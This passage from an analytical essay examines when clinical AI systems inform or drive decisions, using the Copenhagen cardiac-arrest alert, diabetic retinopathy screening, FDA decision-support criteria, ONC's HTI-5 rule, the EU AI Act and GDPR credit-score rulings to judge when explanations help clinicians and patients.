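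IMDRF's newer *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) describes the human's part in more detail, setting out four degrees of autonomy. With non-autonomous software, the user considers the output while making her own decision. Supervised software can affect care without anyone's approval, but a user watches and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only on some results, for example by clearing normal findings and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. Autonomous software affects care with no user involved.

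The same document rates explainability separately, as absent, partial (such as a heatmap) or full (such as a decision tree with details of its training data), so a black box can be non-autonomous and a readable rule can be fully autonomous. The 2025 document supplements the 2014 framework without replacing it. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026) lists both, and in August IMDRF (2026) named Australia, Brazil, China and the EU among the jurisdictions that use the 2014 framework.

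### Three borderline cases

The same risk score can inform decisions on one ward and drive them on another. It informs the doctor if the hospital has no rule for acting on it, because the score comes without a recommendation. But suppose the hospital requires antibiotics within an hour for every score above 20%, and a doctor who disagrees must write a justification and phone a consultant. At three in the morning she will probably prescribe them, so the algorithm drives the decision. In the Data Ethics Commission's scheme, the algorithm's role depends on how person and machine divide the work in the specific case, so a vendor can't settle it in the product description.

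A system that recommends a single antibiotic is harder to classify. The doctor can still prescribe any other antibiotic in the pharmacy, but she may not have one in mind. The recommendation can inform the decision of an infectious disease specialist, who will compare it with the two or three drugs she was already considering. It can drive the decision of a doctor in her first month, who may have no alternative to compare it with. A list of three drugs with their drawbacks might give the new doctor more of a choice than an explanation of why the software picked one.

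With a default order, the software fills in the prescription and the doctor only has to sign. Suppose doctors on a ward sign 1,000 such orders and change the dose in five. The software may be driving their decisions, or it may usually be right. If the default dose was wrong for 50 patients, the doctors let at least 45 errors through, but if it was wrong only for the five they changed, they were exercising real judgement. The hospital can't tell which from the override rate alone, so it also needs to know what doctors do when the default is wrong.

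If the order goes to the pharmacy after half an hour unless someone cancels it, the software is supervised in IMDRF's terms. It fits the Commission's classes less neatly, because the order takes effect automatically but someone can still intervene. If nobody on the ward has time to look at the list, the algorithm in effect determines the treatment.

### The argument from missing grounds

Amann and colleagues use the Commission's classes to argue that whether a system has an explanation can decide which role it plays. They describe an "epistemic gap" when a dispatcher disagrees with an unexplained alert. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

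1. Advice supports a decision only if the clinician has some grounds for weighing it.
2. An alert without an explanation gives her no such grounds.
3. In an emergency she cannot find them elsewhere.
4. So she can only obey the alert or ignore it, which means that the algorithm drives her decision.

They add that the model detects more arrests than the dispatchers, so patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision. They suggest it would probably be best for dispatchers to follow most alerts and look out only for gross errors. But the developers did not design the system for this or present it that way to the dispatchers.

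The conclusion would follow if all three premises were true, but each is open to doubt. The second is the easiest to test with numbers.

### Known accuracy as grounds for acting

A dispatcher who knows how accurate the model is can use that to judge an alert. In the Copenhagen trial, 0.66% of the calls that the model processed concerned cardiac arrests, and its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%. In 10,000 such calls there would be about 66 arrests, and the model would flag 56 of them. It would also flag 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, or about 258. The probability that an alert is real is therefore:

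56 ÷ (56 + 258) ≈ 18%

This agrees with the 17.8% that Blomberg and colleagues measured. The alert raises the probability of an arrest from less than 1% to nearly one in five. Without an alert, it falls to about 0.1%.

Whether 18% is enough to act on depends on how bad the two possible errors are. Sending a full response is justified if:

probability of arrest × harm of missing it > probability of no arrest × harm of a needless response

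With the trial's figures, a missed arrest must therefore be more than about 4.6 times (82.2 ÷ 17.8) as bad as a needless response. Most people would put the ratio far higher, since the patient will probably die without treatment. A dispatcher who had never seen an explanation could still give this calculation as her reason for acting.

However, 18% is the average for all alerts, and the argument is about alerts that the dispatcher doubts. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that full compliance would have meant about 28 extra ambulance dispatches for each additional arrest recognised. So only about 3.4% of the alerts on which the service would otherwise have done less were real. Following them is justified only if a missed arrest is at least about 28 times as bad as a needless response. That may still be true, but the decision is much closer, especially when few ambulances are free.

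A defender of the second premise can also reply that the 18% is the same for every alert, whether the caller has described gasping or the software has misheard a street name. A dispatcher who knows only this figure can choose to act on every alert or on none, but she cannot pick out the false ones. Pierce and colleagues accept a similar limit. They hold that a system's accuracy justifies using it for patients as a group but cannot show where it goes wrong for an individual.

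This reply is correct about the figure, but the dispatcher rarely knows only the figure, because she has also been listening to the call. Suppose that before the alert she put the chance of an arrest at 5%, because the patient had collapsed but seemed to be breathing. An alert is about 33 times as likely in an arrest as in another call (85.0 ÷ 2.6), so it would raise her estimate to about 63%. If she had put the chance at 0.1%, because she could hear the patient complaining in the background, the same alert would raise it only to about 3%. She can therefore have good reasons to treat two identical alerts differently.

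No dispatcher does this arithmetic during a call. It also wrongly assumes that the model's evidence is independent of hers, when both come from the same conversation. If she had already counted the father's snoring as a bad sign, and the alert is also based mostly on the snoring, she should raise her estimate by much less.

An explanation could help with this problem. If the screen highlighted "snoring", she would know that the alert added little to what she had noticed. If it highlighted "his lips are blue", which the caller mentioned while she was typing the address, she would have a reason to change her mind. This seems a better argument for explanations than the claim that an unexplained alert gives no grounds at all, but it holds only if the highlighted words actually produced the alert.

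A calibrated probability would also distinguish alerts from one another. The Copenhagen model already calculates one, but the screen doesn't show it. A dispatcher who saw 70% for one call and 8% for another would have different grounds in each case, even without knowing how the model reached either number. Amann and colleagues allow for this when they say that the system lacks a safeguard without explanations "or other confidence estimates". The second premise is therefore true at most for a bare yes-or-no alert.

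### Grounds from the patient

The third premise conflicts with the protocol that Amann and colleagues themselves describe. Besides obeying or ignoring the algorithm, the dispatcher can ask again about consciousness and breathing.

The question can be quite informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that callers describe abnormal breathing in 80% of real arrests and 20% of false alerts. Of 100 alerts, 18 are real and 82 are false. Callers would describe abnormal breathing in about 14 of the real alerts and 16 of the false ones, so this answer would raise the probability of an arrest from 18% to 47%. A reassuring answer would lower it to about 5%.

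Callers often mistake gasping for breathing, and the alerts the dispatcher doubts are likely to include many such calls, so the answer may be least reliable when she needs it most. But she can test the patient's condition directly by asking better questions, such as how many seconds pass between breaths, whereas an explanation can only help her test the alert.

The premise fits other work better. A doctor who reviews referrals from their paperwork cannot question anyone, and if the software marks one as urgent without giving a reason, she may have only the same paperwork to check it against. In that case, time pressure is not the main problem, because more time would not give her a second source of evidence.

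### Laboratory tests and colleagues' hunches

The first premise is that an algorithm supports a doctor's decision only if the doctor has grounds for weighing its advice. This seems right, but it leaves open which grounds are good enough. Doctors rely on many things that nobody explains to them, and some philosophers think it is a double standard to ask more of software.

Pierce and colleagues imagine a clinician in a busy intensive care unit who receives an interpretation of the data from a human or artificial observer. She will probably care only about the observer's accuracy. They argue that she would be justified in using the most accurate tool available even if the theory behind it turned out to be wrong. They also give an example of an explanation that made physiological sense but misled doctors. Dopamine makes patients produce more urine, so doctors used to give it to prevent acute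 kidney injury, but randomised trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

The most natural comparison is a laboratory test, such as a potassium measurement. Few doctors could describe its chemistry, but they know some of the ways it fails. If red blood cells burst in the tube, potassium leaks out and the result is too high, so a doctor who gets an alarming value from a healthy-looking patient sends a second sample. Running the Copenhagen model again on the same words would give the same alert. The dispatcher therefore has no independent repeat, and also lacks the doctor's list of known causes of error. The developers could supply such a list without explaining any individual alert. For instance, they could tell dispatchers that the model does badly when two people talk at once, if tests showed this.

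A colleague's hunch is a different kind of opaque advice. An experienced nurse may say that she doesn't like the look of a patient without being able to say why. The doctor will usually, and rightly, go and see the patient. But the doctor can also ask the nurse whether it is his colour or his breathing, and may remember how often this nurse has been right. The nurse will also share the responsibility for what happens. Her advantage over the model is that the doctor can question her, even though her stated reasons may not be the real cause of her unease. Her mistakes also stay on one ward, whereas a fault in a model can affect every call in a city.

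A fair standard for the test, the nurse and the model is whether the clinician has a workable way to notice when they are wrong. She can repeat the sample to check a potassium result, or talk to the nurse about the nurse's judgement. To check a model, she might use an explanation, a calibrated probability, a list of known weaknesses or a look at the patient. None of these is required in every case, but if a system offers none of them and the clinician has no other evidence for the decision, she can do little more than follow or reject its output.

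An explanation doesn't always give the dispatcher more choice, and a very persuasive one may reduce it, because an alert is harder to dismiss when it comes with a medical argument. Amann and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring well-validated explanations, but the validation would have to show that dispatchers respond differently to true and false alerts.

The Copenhagen alert is also hard to call algorithm-driven because dispatchers recognised arrests about as often, and as quickly, whether or not they saw it. An output that people mostly disregard hardly restricts their choice. The argument does establish the narrower point that if clinicians cannot tell good alerts from bad ones, the system can change their decisions only by making them more compliant in general. A developer who wants that effect should design and test the system as one that drives decisions. Amann and colleagues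 similarly suggest treating explainability as a design choice about which kind of tool the clinical task needs.

### Who is responsible when the choice is nominal?

The dispatcher is still in charge of the call and is probably liable for the result. Amann and colleagues point out that if the system gives no explanation, she has to give up much of her autonomy while keeping this responsibility. Regulators and courts have their own tests for such roles, but the question is also moral, since it seems unfair to blame someone for an error she could not reasonably have avoided.

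Hindsight makes this worse, because a dispatcher can be found at fault for following a sensible policy whether she doubts the alerts or acts on them. On the estimates above, if she doubts an alert and sends no full response, she will be right about 97% of the time. But an inquiry will examine the few cases in which she was wrong, and in each of them a prominent warning was on her screen. If she follows every alert instead, she might get the blame when another patient has to wait because an ambulance is at a false alarm.

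It seems fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have done differently. The dispatcher can ask the follow-up question and notice that the supposed victim is talking, but she can't change the alert threshold or find out that the model fails with a particular accent. The emergency service chose the threshold, wrote the protocol and decided how much training to give. The developer is responsible for the accuracy claims and for disclosing known weaknesses. If the service wants dispatchers to act on every alert, it should say so in the protocol and accept responsibility for the needless responses.

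Default orders can hide a similar change. Suppose a doctor receives 60 prefilled prescriptions in a shift and needs two minutes to check each one properly, or two hours in total. If the hospital gives her 20 minutes, it has in practice decided that most orders will go through without a proper check, even though she signs them all.

Such arrangements are one reason not to judge a system only by whether a human formally decides. The Data Ethics Commission recommends additional safeguards for algorithms that inform or drive human decisions, because in practice they may have almost as much influence as algorithms that determine the decision.

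An explanation can help an inquiry work out what went wrong, but it can also shift blame onto the clinician. Once the screen has displayed a reason for the prediction, a lawyer or manager can say that she had the chance to catch the error. If she had only four seconds to read it, or if the heatmap would have looked the same for a correct prediction, the explanation makes her easier to blame without helping her prevent the error.

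### What the doctor can tell the patient

A patient who asks why she should take a drug usually wants to know what it will do for her and how it compares with the alternatives. Pierce and colleagues suggest she will want to understand how the doctor connected her data with other people's. The doctor might say that in a trial of patients with the same condition, those who took this drug did better than those who took another. The doctor can give this reason without knowing how the software calculated its recommendation.

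A doctor can explain a decision in medical terms when the algorithm only informs it, because she has medical reasons of her own. This becomes awkward when the algorithm drives the decision. If she prescribed a drug mainly because the software recommended it, a medical argument she puts together afterwards may be sound, but it is not why she chose the drug. She could instead tell the patient that the software compares patients like them with thousands of earlier cases, that it has done well in tests, and that she sees no reason to disagree. Some patients would find that reassuring and others would want a second opinion, but all of them would know what the advice is based on.

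A list of SHAP contributions would rarely help in this conversation. The patient could easily mistake an item on the list for a cause of her illness, and a doctor who has misread the list can't explain it correctly in ordinary language.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. In autonomous screening for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and software decides whether the patient needs an eye specialist or can wait until the next routine screening. No doctor reads the photographs first, so an explanation cannot improve a clinician's judgement at that moment, and the experiments on clinicians' reliance have little relevance here.

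Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have damage that needs a specialist, and the software is right for 90% of those with the damage and 90% of those without.

| | Referred to a specialist | Sent home until the next screening |
|---|---|---|
| Has damage that needs a specialist | 90 | 10 |
| Does not | 90 | 810 |

The algorithm determines only the referral for the 180 people sent to the specialist, who will examine them all, make the diagnosis and correct the 90 false alarms. Nobody will examine the 820 who went home, including the ten with damage, so the algorithm determines their outcome, at least until the next screening. This resembles IMDRF's conditionally autonomous software, where the risk lies mainly in the results that no clinician sees.

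The patient becomes one of the main audiences for an explanation. The Data Ethics Commission says that people affected by an algorithm's decision need enough information to exercise their rights and challenge it. In certain cases it wants the operator to explain the individual decision as well as the general procedure, in a comprehensible, relevant and concrete way. A patient who goes home may most need to know what the software did not look for. Pierce and colleagues observe that medical deep learning has succeeded mostly with narrow questions, such as whether a person with diabetes has retinopathy, rather than broad ones, such as which eye disease someone in the general population has. A patient who takes "no retinopathy" to mean "healthy eyes" could ignore the first signs of glaucoma. She should also know that the software misses some cases, that no doctor has checked her photographs,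 and whom to call if her sight changes.

A referred patient needs a reason to keep the appointment, particularly if she can see well. Showing her the photograph with the suspected bleeding marked might give her one. If this raised attendance from 60% to 70% among the 90 patients who really have damage, nine more of them would see a specialist, even though the software's decision was the same. A clinic could test this by showing the marked photograph to a random half of the referred patients. The mark would still need to show what the software responded to, and the wording would need care because half of these referrals are false alarms.

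The doctor who sends patients for screening also needs information, mostly before the test. She has to know which patients the software is suitable for, how bad the damage must be before it refers someone, and what to do if the photograph is too blurred to read. A heatmap of each result would give her little to act on, because she may have no training in reading retinal photographs. A marked photograph could save some time for the specialist who receives the patient and is trained to read it. But the specialist will examine the whole eye anyway, and the marks might lead her to search less carefully elsewhere.

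Auditors have to protect the patients whom nobody else checks. Explanations of individual results can fail here, because a heatmap made to show evidence of damage may highlight nothing when the software has missed it. An auditor would learn more by having specialists reread a random sample of the photographs that the software cleared. In the example, about 1.2% of the cleared patients have damage, and a rough calculation suggests that specialists would need to reread about 800 cleared cases for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

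Explanations are more useful to an auditor when many are examined together. If the heatmaps from one clinic keep highlighting the same corner of the photograph, there may be dust on the lens. To investigate, the auditor needs the original photographs, the software version and a record of each result. The Data Ethics Commission recommends that operators of sensitive systems log each run of the software when it may cause lasting harm. It also recommends that they describe their data and models in a way that supervisory staff can understand. A patient would have no use for most of this material.

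## What regulators and courts require

Neither US federal law nor EU law requires every clinical AI system to provide explanations, although people often claim otherwise. In the United States, letting clinicians review the basis of a recommendation helps a developer avoid having its software regulated as a medical device. In the EU, the duties depend on the kind of system and on who wants the explanation.

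### The American exemption

In 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before it goes on sale. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. The agency issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers what to expect. To be exempt, software must meet all four of the law's criteria.

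| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Software that marks abnormalities on a scan |
| 2 | Display or analyse medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement | An insulin calculator for patients |
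| 4 | Let her independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not adequately disclose its inputs |

A warning about an interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic can meet all four criteria, and the FDA lists drug interaction alerts among its examples. A chest X-ray classifier fails the first criterion however good its explanations are. It can still be sold as a regulated device, and this guidance would not then require it to show reasons. American device law therefore gives developers an incentive to make their software's advice reviewable but imposes no general duty to do so.

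### What counts as reviewing the basis

For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data

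The first three describe the software as a whole, and much of the third is validation evidence rather than explanation. A developer could supply all three without explaining why the software estimated one patient's risk at 31%.

But the FDA does seem to expect some information about the individual recommendation. In its mammogram example, the developer discloses the size of the training set (100,000 cases from 10 sites) and a performance summary. The software still fails, partly because the doctor cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendations. In another example, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

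The second example is closer to a citation than to an account of the model's calculation. It could suit a language model that cites guidelines, although the guidance gives developers of such systems little direction. The law firm Covington calls the guidance silent on AI. That is nearly right, since the guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" only in passing, as one method a developer might describe.

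The FDA recommends giving doctors information they can understand, and it says some developers may need to test usability. It doesn't recommend testing whether the variables shown in a post hoc explanation are the ones that drove the output. A clear but inaccurate list of variables might therefore look better under Criterion 4 than an honest statement that nobody can tell which variables mattered.

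### Urgency and automation

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also considers how much of the task the software automates. It is concerned about automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. It says this bias increases when action is urgent.

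Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by another law firm, objects that the agency supports this concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The objection is fair, since more recent experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Still, the agency's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on automation bias, because a dispatcher who has no time to read the reasons cannot review them, whether or not urgency makes her more likely to defer to the software.

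The FDA accepts that there is no time for explanations in urgent cases, but concludes that systems used in those cases need regulation, because someone should examine the software beforehand if the clinician can't check its advice. People who cite the lack of time usually draw a different conclusion, that urgent systems should be allowed to do without explanations.

The FDA's 2022 guidance discussed time-critical use under Criterion 3, and the 2026 guidance moved that discussion to Criterion 4. Covington points out that the move changed little in practice because urgent software is still a regulated device. The version of 6 January 2026 still mentioned urgency once under Criterion 3. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) suggested this was an oversight, and the FDA removed the wording when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. Several examples in the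 guidance still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

The new reasoning could matter for explanations, though. Criterion 3 concerns the kind of advice the software gives, which an explanation does not change. Under Criterion 4, a developer could at least try to argue that an explanation readable at a glance makes review possible, since the FDA allows other ways of satisfying the law. The agency would probably be hard to persuade, given its blanket statement about time-sensitive decisions.

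### The same score for the next 24 hours

Under the 2022 guidance, any risk score for a specific disease also failed Criterion 3. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency has deleted that statement. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when software offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

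One of its examples is a score that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP (a blood test used to assess heart failure). The developer can sell this software without complying with the device rules. It remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

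The law still applies to the first version, although Cooley writes that software with a single recommendation can count as "non-device". The agency has only promised not to enforce the law in this case, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that it could withdraw that promise.

The FDA also leaves unclear how far ahead a score must predict to avoid regulation. It would leave alone an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but it gives no rule for predictions a week or a month ahead. A score for sepsis within twelve hours is more clearly regulated, because the guidance lists sepsis alarms as regulated devices.

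The 24-hour example doesn't fit the agency's reasoning well. A doctor who learns that her patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow can easily spend a minute checking a list of four inputs. The FDA seems to be considering how soon harm may follow, but Criterion 4 depends on how long the clinician has to check. A better reason to regulate the short-range score is that a missed heart attack can't be put right later, whereas a mistake in a ten-year forecast can come to light at the next appointment.

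### Health records lose their model cards

Another set of federal rules applies to health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and hospitals need certified ones to avoid reductions in Medicare payments. Under a 2024 rule, developers had until the end of that year to supply facts about the decision support in their systems. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these facts include the intended use, uses outside the system's scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to have access to a plain-language version on the screen or through a link.

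These "model cards" described the model and did not explain individual outputs, but a hospital could have learned from them that the developer had trained a sepsis model only on adults.

ONC is now abolishing the requirement through a new rule, HTI-5, which it published on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 28 December. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the disclosures and the related duties to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it still made this change. The American Hospital Association had asked it to keep the criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

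ONC said when it proposed the repeal that the information lacked demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, it relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers are not neutral, because the repeal saves them money. They may well be right about doctors, who have little reason to read about training data between patients. However, a hospital committee might read a model card before buying the system, and its decision could affect every patient on the ward.

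Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though this will probably be easier for large hospitals than for small ones. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review those contracts. Developers who want the device exemption must still satisfy Criterion 4, which requires much of the same information. ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says that a proposal could appear before the end of 2026, but that it is unclear whether it would include new transparency requirements.

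### What the EU's AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Clinical software can fall into this category if it is medical device software that needs an independent assessment before sale, as most AI for diagnosis or treatment does, or if it is listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 5(d) of the annex covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients.

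Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account where they are available, but does not require every system to have one.

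These two articles therefore do not require every clinical system to explain its reasoning. A more careful claim is that a bare alert from a black box gives a hospital too little to interpret, which might be true of the Copenhagen alert. But a developer could plausibly comply by adding a calibrated probability, a list of known weaknesses and clear instructions, without explaining any individual alert. The duties do not apply yet, so no court has decided how much information is enough.

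Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of almost any system listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover medical device software that is not listed in Annex III.

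| System | Articles 13 and 14 | Right under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that classifies emergency calls, as in Copenhagen | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Software that ranks patients for an ambulance, as in Sweden | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Sepsis alert on a ward, sold as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 | Probably not |
| Drug interaction table that pharmacists wrote by hand | Probably never, since it is unlikely to count as AI | No |

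An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 set these dates, replacing the original ones of August 2026 for systems in Annex III and August 2027 for medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same classification of systems, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027. The dates for medical devices may end up mattering less, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 that most of these duties should no longer apply directly to those devices.

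Some systems will be hard to classify. Triage software in an emergency department can be a medical device and also fall under Annex III, in which case Article 86 should apply. A ward alert that ranks patients by how soon they need a doctor looks like triage, but it is debatable whether it counts as emergency triage.

Even where Article 86 applies, it may not lead to an explanation of the model. Suppose an alert appears during a call in Copenhagen, but the dispatcher decides that the patient is breathing normally. The patient dies, and his daughter asks for an explanation. The service might tell her that the software had flagged a possible cardiac arrest, that the protocol left the decision to the dispatcher, and that the dispatcher relied on the description of his breathing. That answer would cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision without mentioning which words triggered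 the alert. It would also come too late to help the dispatcher. If no alert had appeared, it would be unclear whether the decision was based on the system's output.

### Credit scores at the Court of Justice

A patient who has no right under Article 86 might still have one under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, people who face such decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. A hospital may seem able to avoid both articles by having a doctor sign every decision.

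The EU Court of Justice made that less certain in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank might not have been able to.

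The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, followed in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

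Neither case was about medicine, so what follows is inference. Suppose a vendor's software scores patients for a scarce treatment, and doctors almost always refuse those who score below 40. By analogy with SCHUFA, a court could find that the score is the real decision, even though a doctor signs each refusal. Such software is close to what Germany's Data Ethics Commission calls an algorithm that drives a decision. The consequences could go beyond having to explain the decision, because the GDPR allows fully automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and requires safeguards in both cases.

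The analogy is also open to doubt. The Court's answer concerned a score that one company sends to another, which then decides about a contract. A hospital that runs its own model both produces the score and makes the decision, so the patient can ask it about both. Doctors also usually examine the patient, while a bank may have little except the score.

The Court did not say how often people must follow a score before they draw strongly on it. Agreement alone would be a poor test, because a good doctor and a good model will often agree. Comparing decisions made with the score visible and hidden would be more informative. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers chose the highest-scoring patient far more often when they could see the tool's mark, so the tool clearly influenced them. In Copenhagen, showing the alert changed very little. A court that looked at behaviour might therefore treat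 the two systems differently, although a dispatcher formally decides in both. An explanation that makes clinicians follow a score more often could also make a court more likely to treat the decision as automated.

If the second ruling applied to clinical scores, it would favour counterfactual explanations, such as telling a patient what his sepsis risk would have been with normal lactate. The words "actually applied" also suggest that an explanation must be faithful to the original model, so a surrogate that reaches the same score from different inputs would probably not meet the requirement.

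### Should the law require explanations?

Amann and colleagues advised against a general legal duty in 2022, mainly because sound explanations of neural networks are hard to produce. Later evidence on explanation methods supports their position. If a law simply required an explanation, vendors could comply by adding an untested heatmap, and some clinicians might accept more wrong advice as a result. Few black-box systems could currently comply with a law requiring explanations that are faithful and improve decisions. Such a law would come close to the ban on types of algorithm that Amann and colleagues also oppose, and patients could lose some accurate systems.

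The best argument for a duty to explain is that the people who need explanations often have no power to obtain them. A patient cannot negotiate with a software company, and a small hospital may not be able to either. In Copenhagen, the vendor's control over the model limited which explanations anyone could try. Developers also seem unlikely to provide explanations unprompted, since few of the studies that Wadie and colleagues reviewed mentioned explainability.

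This is a good reason for narrower duties that do not depend on better explanation methods. A vendor can disclose its training data and known weaknesses, let a hospital query the model with altered inputs, and keep the records that an inquiry would need. A hospital can give a patient the main reasons for a decision afterwards. None of these duties requires an explanation beside every output, and Amann and colleagues' objection hardly applies to them. On this view, the repeal of the American model card requirement looks like a mistake, even if few doctors read the cards.

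Under the American exemption, the FDA doesn't review software that meets all four criteria before it is sold, so nobody at the agency checks the validation studies that the developer describes. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. The exemption is based on the assumption that a clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions. The FDA already suggests usability testing for some products under Criterion 4. It could ask developers to include wrong recommendations in those tests and report how often clinicians reject them.

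## Assessing a system step by step

A hospital can work through the five questions step by step, starting with the easiest to answer and ending with an experiment. Some answers end the assessment early, so many hospitals would never need the experiment.

| Step | Answers that can settle the matter | Answers that only shift the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the reader and the purpose | Nobody can say what the reader would do differently | The reader is a junior rather than a specialist |
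| 2. Fix the algorithm's role | No clinician takes part in the decision | The clinician may disagree but rarely does |
| 3. Measure the time available | The delay would harm patients more than any plausible gain would help them | The reader is busy, but the patient can wait |
| 4. Look for a readable model or a faithful explanation | A readable model is just as accurate, or the explanation fails a faithfulness test | Two explanation methods disagree |
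| 5. Check what researchers have validated | Nobody has tested the model in realistic use | Clinicians say they like the explanation |
| 6. Compare decisions with and without the explanation | The result is precise enough to show a worthwhile gain or rule one out | The result is compatible with both a gain and a loss |

The first step should produce a testable claim, such as "First-year doctors will reject more of the doses that are too high", so that the hospital knows what to count in the last step. "Doctors will understand the model better" is too vague. The law may also require an explanation for someone else, such as a patient who can ask for reasons afterwards, but that doesn't mean the clinician needs those reasons on her screen.

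For the third step, someone can watch a few dozen real decisions and record how long staff take to act on the output, then time the same staff reading the explanation. In the fourth step, one clear failure rules out an explanation, but one that passes is only worth testing further. If the explanation is rejected, the hospital may have to return to the second step, because the system may drive the decisions of clinicians who can't judge its advice.

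If the model fails the fifth step, the hospital shouldn't use it yet, with or without explanations. If only the explanation is unvalidated, the hospital can still use the model and keep the explanation for developers.

The last step is to hold the predictions constant and randomize whether users see an explanation. Stan and colleagues recommend measuring error detection, correct acceptance and rejection of advice, time, workload and users' opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes comparing the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty. A fourth group with the prediction and uncertainty but no explanation would also be useful, because a simple probability might provide most of the benefit.

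The assessment can end in one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | When it fits |
|---|---|
| No explanation at the point of care | Nobody could act on it in time, or the comparison rules out a worthwhile gain |
| Explanation for developers and auditors only | It helps to find faults but is too slow or too poorly tested for live decisions |
| A short cue | The reader has only seconds but can check one fact |
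| A full explanation | The reader has time and a way to check it, and decisions improve |
| A different model | A readable model predicts about as well, or the present model fails validation |

### One model in two settings

The factors have to be multiplied. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and its explanations would reveal 30% of the errors to anyone who read them. In a clinic, doctors read 80% of the explanations, and when they suspect an error, they can confirm it 90% of the time by examining the patient. They would correct about 11 of the 50 errors (50 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9).

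In an emergency call centre with the same model, dispatchers might read 20% of the explanations and confirm 30% of their suspicions. They would then correct about one error. If the explanations revealed twice as many errors, dispatchers would still correct only about two, because they would have little time to read and no good way to check their suspicions. Reading the explanations would also delay help for some patients.

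The clinic's gain is also fragile. If the explanations led doctors to reject just 1% of the 950 correct outputs, the clinic would lose nine or ten correct decisions, nearly as many as it gained.

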